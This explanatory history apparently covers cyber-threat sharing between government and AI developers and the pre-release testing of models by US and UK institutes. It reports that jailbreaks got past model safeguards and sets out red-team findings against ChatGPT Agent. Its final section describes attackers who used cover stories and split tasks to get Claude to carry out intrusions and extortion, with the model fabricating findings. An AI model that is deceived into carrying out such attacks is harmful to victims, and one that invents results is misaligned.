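# Sharing information on AI-enabled cyberattacks between government and AI developers, and who bears the risk of outside model testing

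## Background, 1998 to 2022: how companies and governments came to share cyber-threat information

AI developers and government security agencies share information about cyberattacks in which the attackers use AI. More recently, some developers have also let agencies test their models before release to measure how much the models would help an attacker. Both practices exist because each side knows things the other doesn't. A developer can see what its customers ask a model to do, and may spot an intruder before the victims do. An agency such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) tracks foreign hacking groups and can run classified tests, but it has no general access to the requests customers send to a company's models.

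Three questions come up at every stage of this history. How much does shared access help detect attacks? What can leak once an outside organisation holds a model or the credentials to use one? Who is responsible for the damage when a test or transfer goes wrong?

The developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The government bodies involved include security agencies, in the United States chiefly the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain are newer bodies that exist to test models. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, banks and hospitals, are obvious targets, and in the United States most of them are private firms. Testing can also affect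 people outside these arrangements, such as the owner of a website that a model breaks into by accident, who have not agreed to the test and usually will not know it is happening.

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it by further training without the developer's knowledge, and the developer cannot recall a stolen copy. Most customers of the leading companies have only interface access, which means they send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The developer can monitor those requests, cut a customer off, and cancel a stolen password in minutes.

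Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from helping with harmful work. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and they add separate filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Testers who want to know what a model can do, including what its safeguards would normally block, may ask for a reduced-safeguard version, in which the refusals or filters are weakened. That version would also be more valuable to anyone who stole it.

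A threat indicator is a technical sign of an attack, such as the internet address an intruder works from, the fingerprint of a malicious file or a telltale pattern of behaviour. A defender who receives the address can block it. Companies and governments had exchanged indicators for more than two decades before they began to exchange access to frontier models, and most of what people know about how such exchanges go wrong comes from that period.

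### The sharing centres and the law of 2015

The American arrangements date from 22 May 1998, when a presidential directive told officials to encourage the owners of critical infrastructure to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), which are still in use. As *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) describes the plan, members of a centre would tell each other about breaches and how to prevent them, and the centre would pass on government information about the threats and attacks that agencies faced. Joining and reporting were both voluntary. The information technology industry announced its own centre in January 2001 with 19 companies, and finance, telecommunications, energy and chemicals formed others, according to *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005).

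Leaks from the organisations that held the information were an early complaint. In January 2003 the security firm Next Generation Software Services claimed that CERT, a government-sponsored centre that collects reports of software flaws, had passed the firm's reports to third parties, including potential competitors. The firm broke off relations with CERT. Gal-Or and Ghose also report that a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems package and posted the details to a public mailing list. Many companies did not report incidents at all. In a 2002 survey cited by Gordon and colleagues, about 48 percent of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10 percent notified an ISAC.

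Companies kept quiet about intrusions partly because they feared legal trouble. A company that reported one might give evidence to a plaintiff, break a privacy law, prompt an antitrust complaint by talking to its rivals, or alert its own regulator. Congress addressed these fears more or less individually in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing law), which became law on 18 December 2015 and first lapsed at the end of September 2025. The law does not require companies to share information, to act on warnings they receive, or to warn others.

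The law depends on two definitions. A *cyber threat indicator* is information necessary to describe or identify malicious reconnaissance, a method of defeating a security control, a security vulnerability, a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in, the remote control of hijacked machines, the actual or potential harm from an incident, or any other attribute of a threat, if no other law forbids the company to disclose it. A *defensive measure* is an action, device, procedure, signature or technique, applied to an information system, that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. The definition excludes anything that destroys, substantially harms or gives unauthorised access to a system belonging to somebody who has not consented, so a company may block an attacker's traffic, but the law does not authorise it to break into the attacker's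 server.

For material within those definitions, the most valuable protection is immunity from suit. Courts must dismiss a claim against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator or defensive measure if the company did so as the law prescribes. To get this immunity when sharing with the federal government, a company must generally use the Department of Homeland Security's channel. There are exceptions, such as follow-up conversations and a regulated firm's dealings with its own regulator. A company that takes new information directly to the NSA therefore generally lacks this immunity, though it keeps some of the law's other protections.

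The antitrust provision lets competitors exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help each other prevent or investigate attacks, without violating antitrust law. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and exchanging plans for future competition remain illegal. Two AI developers could share information about a hacker who uses both of their products, but the provision would not cover an agreement between them on when to release their next models.

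Shared indicators are also exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act and state public-records laws. Sharing them does not waive a company's legal privilege or trade-secret protection. Agencies may not use the information to regulate the company's lawful activities or to bring an enforcement action over them, but they may use it to inform new rules on the security of computer systems. Law enforcement may use it in limited cases, such as those involving threats of death or serious economic harm, identity theft or espionage.

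In return, before the company shares an indicator, it must check for personal information about specific individuals that is not directly related to the threat, and remove any that it knows is there. It may use software to do this. The government then screens the material again.

### Why handing over a model is a different act

Weights do not fit easily into the first of the two definitions, because an indicator describes a threat and weights do not describe any particular attack. They are a working product with many uses, and an agency wants to test them because nobody yet knows everything they can do. The rule on personal information is workable for a list of addresses, but it is not obvious how it would apply to billions of numbers.

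The definition of a defensive measure comes closer to covering a shared model. A developer that gave a power company a model to search the company's own software for flaws could reasonably argue that it had shared a technique for detecting vulnerabilities. A test of a model's skill at attack is much harder to describe that way. The definition also excludes tools that substantially harm the systems of people who have not consented, so a version of a model with reduced safeguards, which might cause such harm, is unlikely to qualify.

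Even if one grants the definition, the 2015 law's immunity covers only suits over the act of sharing or receiving information. Suppose a tester runs a borrowed model in a practice network, and the model gets out and damages a stranger's server. The stranger would sue over how the tester ran the test, and perhaps over how the developer built the model, and the law has no rule on who pays for the damage.

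A report that a model has discovered an unknown flaw in a widely used program describes a security vulnerability, which is on the 2015 law's list. A developer's account of the addresses and methods of an attacker who misused its product also qualifies, once the developer has removed unrelated personal details. Test findings can therefore be shared under that law, but sharing the model that produced them requires a separate contract. A leak of the model's weights also has more lasting effects than a leak of an indicator, because whoever has the weights keeps the capability for good. When an indicator leaks, the attacker learns that defenders have noticed him and moves to another address.

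### Why companies share too little

Legal risk turns out to be only part of the explanation for corporate silence. Gordon and colleagues built a model of two firms from which they removed nearly every obvious reason for secrecy: neither firm profits from the other's misfortune, and sharing carries no cost in reputation. Each firm *i* chooses how much to spend on security, *x*ᵢ. It also benefits from a fraction θⱼ of what its partner *j* spends, where θⱼ is the proportion of the partner's security information that the partner shares. If a breach would cost the firm *L*ᵢ and occurs with probability *P*ᵢ, the firm picks *x*ᵢ to minimise

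*P*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, θⱼ*x*ⱼ) · *L*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ.

A firm spends on security until the last dollar saves one dollar of expected loss. In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared information perfectly substitutes for a dollar of the firm's own spending. A firm that would spend *x*ᵢ* on its own therefore spends *x*ᵢ* − θⱼ*x*ⱼ when it receives information worth θⱼ*x*ⱼ from another firm, and it keeps the savings.

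As an invented example, suppose each of two firms would spend 10 on security if alone, and each shares half of what it knows. Each then spends about 6.7, receives the equivalent of 3.3 from the other, and is as secure as before at two-thirds of the cost. This result supports ISACs. Now suppose firm 1 stops sharing while firm 2 continues. Firm 2 gets no help and has to spend the full 10. Firm 1 receives half of that and needs to spend only 5. Firm 1 has cut its spending by a quarter because firm 2 spends more when it gets less help, and firm 1 receives half the benefit of that extra spending. Firm 2 gets nothing in return for sharing, so it has no reason to continue. The paper proves that, in general, if firms may choose how much to share, the only equilibrium (an outcome from which neither firm gains by changing its choice alone) is that both share nothing.

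Whether sharing makes anyone safer depends on how shared information and a firm's own spending combine. In one of the paper's examples, they reinforce each other enough that the probability of a breach falls. In another, with a potential loss of 100, the firm responds to sharing by cutting its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and the probability of a breach rises slightly, from about 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The firm is still better off because it saves more on security than it loses in expected damage, so sharing can make security cheaper without improving it.

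Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more optimistic conclusion because their model includes customers. Two firms sell competing products. Each first decides how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then sets its price. Sharing has a "leakage cost", because news of a firm's breaches may get out and frighten buyers away, and this cost rises faster the more the firm reveals. But customers who know that a firm learns from its rival's experience trust it more and buy more. If this effect is strong enough, sharing and security spending become complements, meaning that when one firm does more of either, the other responds by doing more of both. The incentive to share is greatest for large firms and in highly competitive industries, where better security helps firms avoid a price war. Firms never share everything, because the leakage cost eventually outweighs the benefit, and they share nothing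 if sharing puts customers off.

So the disagreement comes down to whether customers notice and reward what happens inside a sharing group. That seems plausible for a vendor of security software, but less so for a water company with a local monopoly. Neither paper tests its model on data, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that rigorous empirical work was missing.

Their result also suggests a limit to what the 2015 law could do. Immunity, antitrust relief and secrecy lower the cost of sharing, and should help with the losses that Gal-Or and Ghose call leakage. But the two firms in the earlier model withhold information even when sharing costs them nothing, and the law does not pay firms to contribute. Gordon and colleagues worked out one scheme that would remove the incentive to withhold, under which each member pays for the losses its partners actually suffer, minus a fixed subsidy equal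 to the losses expected if everyone behaved ideally. In the version they analyse, the organiser has to know every member's potential losses and chances of a breach, which any ISAC is unlikely to find out. They mention subsidised insurance and regulation as alternatives, but warn that a badly designed incentive could encourage breaches.

### What the government's sharing system delivered

In March 2016 the Department of Homeland Security launched Automated Indicator Sharing, the main channel for exchanges under the new law. A participant submits an indicator in a standard machine-readable format, software flags possible personal data, an analyst removes what is irrelevant to the threat, and the system sends the rest to the other participants for free. Indicators from classified sources take longer to share because no automatic link joins the top-secret system to the unclassified one, so analysts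 remove the secret material and transfer the rest by email. The explanation of why an address is suspicious may stay classified, in which case the recipient gets little more than the address.

The department's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) audits the arrangement every two years. DHS OIG (2017) found that the department had met the law's basic requirements but had put speed and volume ahead of quality. The next audit, *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (DHS OIG 2020), shows that nearly all participants joined to receive indicators, not to share them. Only 2 of 188 participants contributed any in 2017, and 9 of 252 did in 2018. Of the 17 participants the auditors interviewed, 11 said that the indicators lacked the context needed to decide what to do, and 6 had to fill the gaps from other sources; 5 called the system effective or helpful.

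This looks very much like the free riding that the economists had predicted. Trade coverage at the time supports that reading, with SC Magazine's *Companies that opt out of DHS threat sharing platform* reporting calls for better data and a more tangible return for taking part. The audit also gives practical explanations. Nobody worked on the system full time in 2017 and 2018, and the share of working hours its manager spent on it fell from 50 to 20 percent. Some participants had incompatible file formats or wanted training in how to send information back. Unwillingness and inability probably both limited sharing, but the audit's findings aren't enough to separate the two.

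For 2019 and 2020, CISA reported a further rise of more than 162 percent in the indicators it shared and received. In DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), auditors could not reproduce the figure because CISA staff had no direct access to the databases and the documents they supplied were incomplete and contradicted each other. Participants also complained of false positives, some of which were known, harmless addresses. A firm that acts on one of those blocks legitimate traffic. The auditors interviewed only eight organisations, so these complaints are weak evidence of how common the problem was. The audit also found that information sharing helped after the SolarWinds compromise, in which intruders got into many networks through a widely used software product. Malware information that organisations shared helped CISA and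 a military cyber unit to analyse the malware and trace its origins.

The system then shrank. The figures below come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), which covers the system through 2024.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | not given |
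| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10,281,582 |

The last column needs some caution. The auditors could not verify part of it, and at least the early totals seem to count many indicators twice. The 2017 total is exactly the sum of 1.4 million indicators in the federal feed and 332,389 in the private one, but DHS OIG noted in 2020 that the federal feed already included the private indicators.

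Double counting cannot explain the 93 percent fall between 2020 and 2022, however. The fall came when a single federal agency that had been supplying about 9 million indicators stopped sharing them. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, which reported on the 2024 audit, attributes the agency's decision to security concerns about the transfer of its information. Fear of leaks thus measurably reduced sharing even inside the government, where lawsuits and market share were not concerns. The recovery in 2024 also came mostly from one source, a private cybersecurity platform that joined that March and supplied 89 percent of the public collection and 83 percent of the federal one.

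It is hard to judge whether CISA's threat-sharing system is worth the money. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* noted that the 2024 audit faulted CISA for missing information on the programme's funding. A year later, officials put the running cost at an average of $1 million a month. For its 2025 audit, DHS OIG asked 135 participants for their views and heard from 10, none of them federal. Those 10 found the system useful and effective, but people who answer such a request are likely to be the satisfied ones.

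Inspectors general from several departments jointly found that sharing had improved over 2021 and 2022, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology. The Homeland Security system lost most of its volume in those same years, but both findings can be true because the joint review covers exchanges across the federal government, including the intelligence agencies. Agencies may well have been getting better at sharing with each other while sharing with private companies fell sharply. Since AI developers are private companies, the Homeland Security audits are more relevant to them.

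CISA had a second channel, which sent classified indicators to accredited commercial providers so they could block attacks on their customers' networks. It carried 673 indicators in 2017 and 13,163 in 2020, a tiny fraction of the unclassified flow. These counts don't measure the indicators' value, since one indicator from an intelligence source could matter more than many outdated addresses.

Researchers outside government have meanwhile measured how much any one source of threat data actually sees. Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, compared public and commercial feeds on a common set of measures, including coverage and accuracy, and found serious limitations in the data for the defensive purposes its suppliers advertise. Bouwman and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, looked at the expensive end of the market. They took the indicators of two leading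 paid vendors and set them against each other and against four large open feeds. Only 13.0 percent of the first vendor's indicators appeared in the second vendor's set, and only 1.3 percent of the second's in the first's. (The second set must have been about ten times as large.)

To test whether the vendors were just watching different attackers, the researchers narrowed the comparison to 22 hacking groups that both claimed to track, and the average overlap fell to between 2.5 and 4.0 percent. The few indicators that appeared in both feeds reached the second one about a month after the first on average, and an attacker can change addresses many times in a month.

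Two vendors are a small sample, and the low overlap between them could have two explanations. Each vendor may see a different small part of a very large field, in which case pooling their data would help a great deal. Or much of the data may be noise, in which case pooling would mostly add false alarms like those CISA's participants complained about. Without a complete list of real attacks, nobody can tell which explanation is closer to the truth. Jin, Kim and colleagues, who gathered about six million items of publicly shared threat data for *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, note that few empirical studies have examined how well such data helps mitigate attacks. The case for adding AI developers to the exchange is strongest if each vendor sees only a small part of the field, because users' requests to a model are a part that no address feed covers.

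## 2023 to 2025: the first agreements to test unreleased models

On 21 July 2023 seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. According to *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the companies agreed to red teaming, in which both staff and outsiders would attack the models to find weaknesses, including cyber risks. They also agreed to share information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

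The July commitments, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market. Under a literal reading, a company could release a model that only matched GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, without being committed to having it tested. The September version changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. An Associated Press report, published by PBS as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

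### Scoring the promises

Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues did some of that checking from the outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in the 16 companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team blames much of the disagreement on vague commitments.

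The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. Nine of the 16 companies got the point for sharing information with other companies, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing it with government.

Those two companies earned the point by signing agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's name until June 2025) examine their models. The point therefore shows that a company agreed to give access, but not how much information was exchanged. All 16 companies also belonged to a consortium that the institute ran, which earned each of them a separate point for joining a forum. The researchers did not count this as sharing information with the government, because they found no evidence that members told the government anything there that was not already public. Only seven companies got credit for joining a forum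 that shares information about risks, mostly the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public document. The company may still have shared information. Google, for example, got no point for sharing with government, yet UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, from December 2025, describes two years of collaboration that included testing frontier models. Google had probably been giving a government access during the study period without publishing enough to earn the point. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that a company may lack the authority to disclose what it has told a government. Still, they recount that MIT Technology Review reporters questioned the first seven signatories in 2024 and also found less progress on information sharing than on red teaming.

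Companies scored worst on protecting weights. The study gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The lower figure fits the individual scores. Eleven companies met none of the three indicators, three met two, and the other two must have met one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48. Secrecy may explain some of the low scores, since describing defences in detail helps attackers. But the lack of disclosure also meant that in 2024 outsiders had almost no way to judge how well most developers guarded their own models, let alone how well a government tester would guard a copy.

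### What the agreements contain

The US institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum of understanding with each company, under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

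Neither the institute nor the companies appear to have released these memoranda. The announcement does not specify how long the agreements last, what must stay confidential, who owns the results or may publish them, or who pays if a test causes damage. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company could veto the publication of a bad result. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not include every frontier developer.

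The government did publish an agreement between two of its own departments, Energy and Commerce. The memorandum (Department of Energy, 2024) allowed NIST, the two departments and the national laboratories to exchange information as their joint work on AI required. The laboratories include some that work on nuclear weapons, so they have expertise that NIST lacks. But sharing a developer's confidential findings with more organizations also means they could leak from more places. It is not public whether the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic restrict such sharing.

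Britain had started testing earlier. In April 2024, UK AISI tested models already available to the public, and its *Fourth progress report* announced the results, the first it had published. It then tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June and shared the results with the American institute, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes an earlier memorandum in which the two governments agreed to develop tests together.

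More British documents are public, but they contain few firm obligations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), UK AISI's parent department, published memoranda with three developers in 2025. In February's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the parties agreed to continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI. July's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) raises the possibility of a new programme for sharing technical information. December's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is the most specific. It lasts 36 months and promises UK AISI "priority technical access" to Google's frontier models, but does not define the phrase.

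All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. None has terms on who owns test results or who is liable if a test causes damage, for example to someone's server. The Google memorandum requires both sides to follow privacy law when they share data, which protects personal information but does little for a company's trade secrets. Each memorandum also leaves any separate binding agreements unaffected, so UK AISI may well have contracts with these companies that cover confidentiality and liability.

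The arrangements are voluntary, so a developer can decline to take part. Anthropic later withheld one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from British pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### How deeply a tester can look

A government may receive a model weeks before the public but be able to do no more with it than an ordinary customer could. How much testers can learn about a model's hacking skill depends heavily on the form of access they have, and each deeper form lets them learn something they couldn't with shallower access.

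A tester needs only the public interface to give a model hacking exercises and count how many it completes. Using that interface is also the realistic way to find out what an ordinary criminal with a subscription would get. But when the model fails, the tester often can't tell whether it lacked the skill, refused to help or was blocked by a filter.

A reduced-safeguard version removes most of that confusion. Suppose a model on the public interface completes 2 out of 10 exercises, fails 3 and refuses 5. With its refusals removed, the same model might complete 6. An attacker who got around the safeguards would have a model that completes 6, so a tester who had seen only the public version would badly underestimate the danger. Testers also need the normal version to measure how well the safeguards work.

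The score alone does not show why a model failed the other four exercises. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often hide some or all of it from customers. A tester who can read it may find that the model worked out the whole attack and then mistyped a command, an error that a slightly better model or a patient human would correct. Because written reasoning can omit things that influenced the answer, some testers also want the model's internal values, which are the numbers it computes between receiving a request and producing a reply. These may help show whether the model has recognised an exercise as a test and is behaving differently because of it.

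Fine-tuning is further training on examples that the tester chooses, such as solved hacking exercises. A model may have skills that no prompt has yet brought out, and a modest amount of fine-tuning can show how easily they could be brought out. Anyone who stole the weights could also fine-tune the model, so testers can learn more about the consequences of a theft from this form of access than from any other. The developer can run the training on its own machines and keep the weights there.

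If the developer lets testers work directly with the weights on its premises, they can run experiments that its interface doesn't allow. They can change the model's internal values and see how its behaviour changes, or search systematically for a request that triggers hidden behaviour. They can also check that the model they are testing is the one the company plans to release. The developer still controls the building and the computers, and can see which questions the testers ask.

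That last point is the main reason for an agency to want its own copy. Having the weights adds fairly little to what a tester can learn about the model in general, but it lets the agency run exercises that it can't show the company, such as ones based on a foreign power's methods or on a software flaw that only the agency knows about. But the developer loses all control over what happens to the weights, so it could reasonably refuse this form of access even if it agreed to every other.

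The American and British institutes had reached the middle of this range by the end of 2025, as far as public accounts show. OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers versions without some or all of their safeguards. The testers also saw some of the safeguards' internal workings. OpenAI showed UK AISI the reasoning of the models that monitor its systems, and Anthropic showed both institutes the scores its filters assign. Neither company's account includes fine-tuning, the main model's internal values or any handover of weights.

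CAISI had deeper access to Chinese models, whose developers had published the weights for anyone to download, so it didn't need their permission to run its evaluations. When it evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it ran the weights on machines it chose, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. (This presumably applies only to the models with public weights, since the comparison also included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.) NIST reported that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model with public weights. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* ranks it as the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models.

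### The joint tests of late 2024

The two institutes published their first joint report on testing a model before its release in November 2024. It covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 22 October. A second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, followed in December. Before each release, the institutes tested the model for a limited period and gave the company their initial findings.

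The cyber tests worked much the same way in both cases. The testers' software gave the model a task and tools, the model proposed a command, and the software ran it in a closed virtual environment and returned the result. This repeated until the model finished or used up its allowance. The US exercises came from 40 public hacking challenges, each of which hides a piece of text that the contestant must break in to find. For o1, the US testers allowed 100 messages per attempt and ten attempts per challenge, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

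By this method o1 solved 45 percent of the challenges and the best older model solved 35 percent, a difference of four challenges. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* adds that o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. The upgraded Sonnet had solved 32.5 percent of the American challenges, against 35 percent for its best rival, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. That is a difference of one challenge out of 40, which gives no reason to think either model is better.

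UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately to reduce the chance that a model's training data included the answers. At the level it calls "cybersecurity apprentice", Sonnet solved 36 percent and the best earlier model solved 29 percent. The full technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives o1 and the best earlier model 46 percent each at this level, but NIST's summary of the same test gives o1 36 percent. It is therefore unclear from these documents whether o1 matched the earlier model or fell well short of it.

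All of these scores are best treated as minimums. The institutes spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and more attempts might have brought more successes. The early version of o1 also had trouble using its tools, so the testers had to adapt their software to help it recover from errors. In their report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) expected users with more time to find better ways to use the model and more thorough ways around its safeguards. They also warned against treating the results as a verdict on whether a model was safe to release.

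The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet, and those results were clearer. The US testers tried public jailbreaks, which are requests written to make a model answer what it should refuse, and these worked in most cases. UK AISI added some of its own and routinely got past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

For o1, cyber experts from the NSA and CISA read transcripts of the model's attempts and commented on how realistic the challenges were and on the model's strengths and weaknesses. Pre-release testing is meant to allow this kind of exchange, in which people who follow real hacking groups judge a model that the public can't yet use. The institutes published the scores but much less of what these experts thought, and UK AISI also withheld its biology findings on both models.

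### The flaws that CAISI and UK AISI found in 2025

The 2024 tests mostly measured what a model could do. In 2025 both institutes also worked with the companies for months at a time to find and fix weaknesses in their products. OpenAI described this work in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published on 12 September. The table lists what they disclosed.

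| Tester and target | Flaws disclosed | Access beyond a customer's | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | 2 | Early access to the product; later tests used the released version | Within one business day |
| UK AISI, on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | More than a dozen reports | Prototype safeguards, versions with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, the monitors' reasoning, some protections switched off | Not given |
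| CAISI and UK AISI, on Anthropic's filters | Five examples, no total | Prototype filters, versions from unprotected to fully protected, design documents, filter scores | Not given |

ChatGPT Agent operates a computer on its user's behalf. Under certain conditions, the two flaws could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it then found a way past those protections that worked about half the time.

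UK AISI's work with OpenAI began in May 2025 and ran through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings roughly every week. UK AISI would break a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would try again. By the end, getting past the whole system took sophisticated techniques, and developing such an attack set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker before it succeeded. One of the attacks on Anthropic's system led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing only the vulnerability that the attack had exposed. Another was so recent that Anthropic was still using it to make improvements when it published its account.

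Skilled government testers found flaws that the companies had missed. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, so UK AISI was not just finding easy flaws in an untested system. How much deeper access contributed is less clear. Both companies credit it, and UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also calls in-depth access necessary. Yet the most clearly documented success, the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, came from tests of a product that was already on sale. CAISI's early access had helped it understand the design, but an able attacker with an ordinary account might eventually have found the same flaws.

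OpenAI also acknowledges that UK AISI found some failures that a malicious user without its access and expertise would have found much harder to reach. Deep access can therefore expose weaknesses before anyone else finds them, but some of the dozen or so reports concerned flaws that posed little immediate danger, so the number of reports overstates the number of attacks prevented. A better measure would be to give two equally skilled teams the same number of hours, one with deep access and the other with a customer's account, and see which of their findings real attackers later discovered independently. Neither company describes such a comparison.

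The companies also chose what to publish. A company has more reason to announce a flaw fixed in a day, as OpenAI did, than one that took four months to fix or a test that found nothing, so the only published repair time is a poor guide to the usual one. CAISI's own statement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), refers readers to the companies' posts and adds no figures. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, by May 2026, when it announced further agreements. If most of those evaluations found serious flaws, the published cases are typical and the argument for deep access is strong, but the published cases could equally be the best few of more than 40.

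## 2025: developers see AI-run attacks first, while the sharing channels falter

While the two institutes tested how models could help an attacker, developers' own investigators were finding real attackers among their customers. In August and November 2025, Anthropic described two campaigns in which hackers had used its model, Claude, to do much of the work of breaking into networks. A developer that detects such an attack can warn victims who haven't noticed it. But the US channels for passing on these warnings faltered in 2025 and had only partly recovered by late 2026.

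### Two campaigns run through Claude

The first campaign, described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), was extortion. A criminal used Claude Code, a tool in which the model writes programs and runs them on the user's computer, against possibly 17 or more organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions, with a cover story about testing networks under official contracts. Claude then scanned thousands of remote-access points for weak ones, collected passwords, disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools and sorted the stolen data. Ransomware gangs usually lock their victims' files, but this criminal threatened to publish them instead. Claude analysed the victims' finances to estimate what each could pay, and wrote ransom notes that mostly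 demanded between $75,000 and $500,000.

A person directed that operation throughout, but the second campaign needed much less direction, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. (Some press coverage wrongly reported 30 breaches.) The hackers built a program that split each attack into small jobs and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked like routine technical work, and the hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms doing authorised tests.

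Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the number and pace of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an attack for it and breaking in, while a person spent two to 10 minutes reviewing and approving. In another, Claude took two to six hours to search and copy a database, and the person took five to 20 minutes. The person's share of the total time was at most about 14 percent in either sequence.

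None of that includes the time the hackers spent building the control program. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part and estimated that the same campaign would have taken about ten people without AI. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and "discoveries" that were already public, so the hackers had to check its results. The 80 to 90 percent figure therefore fairly describes the routine work once the system was running, but overstates how far the campaign could have gone without skilled people.

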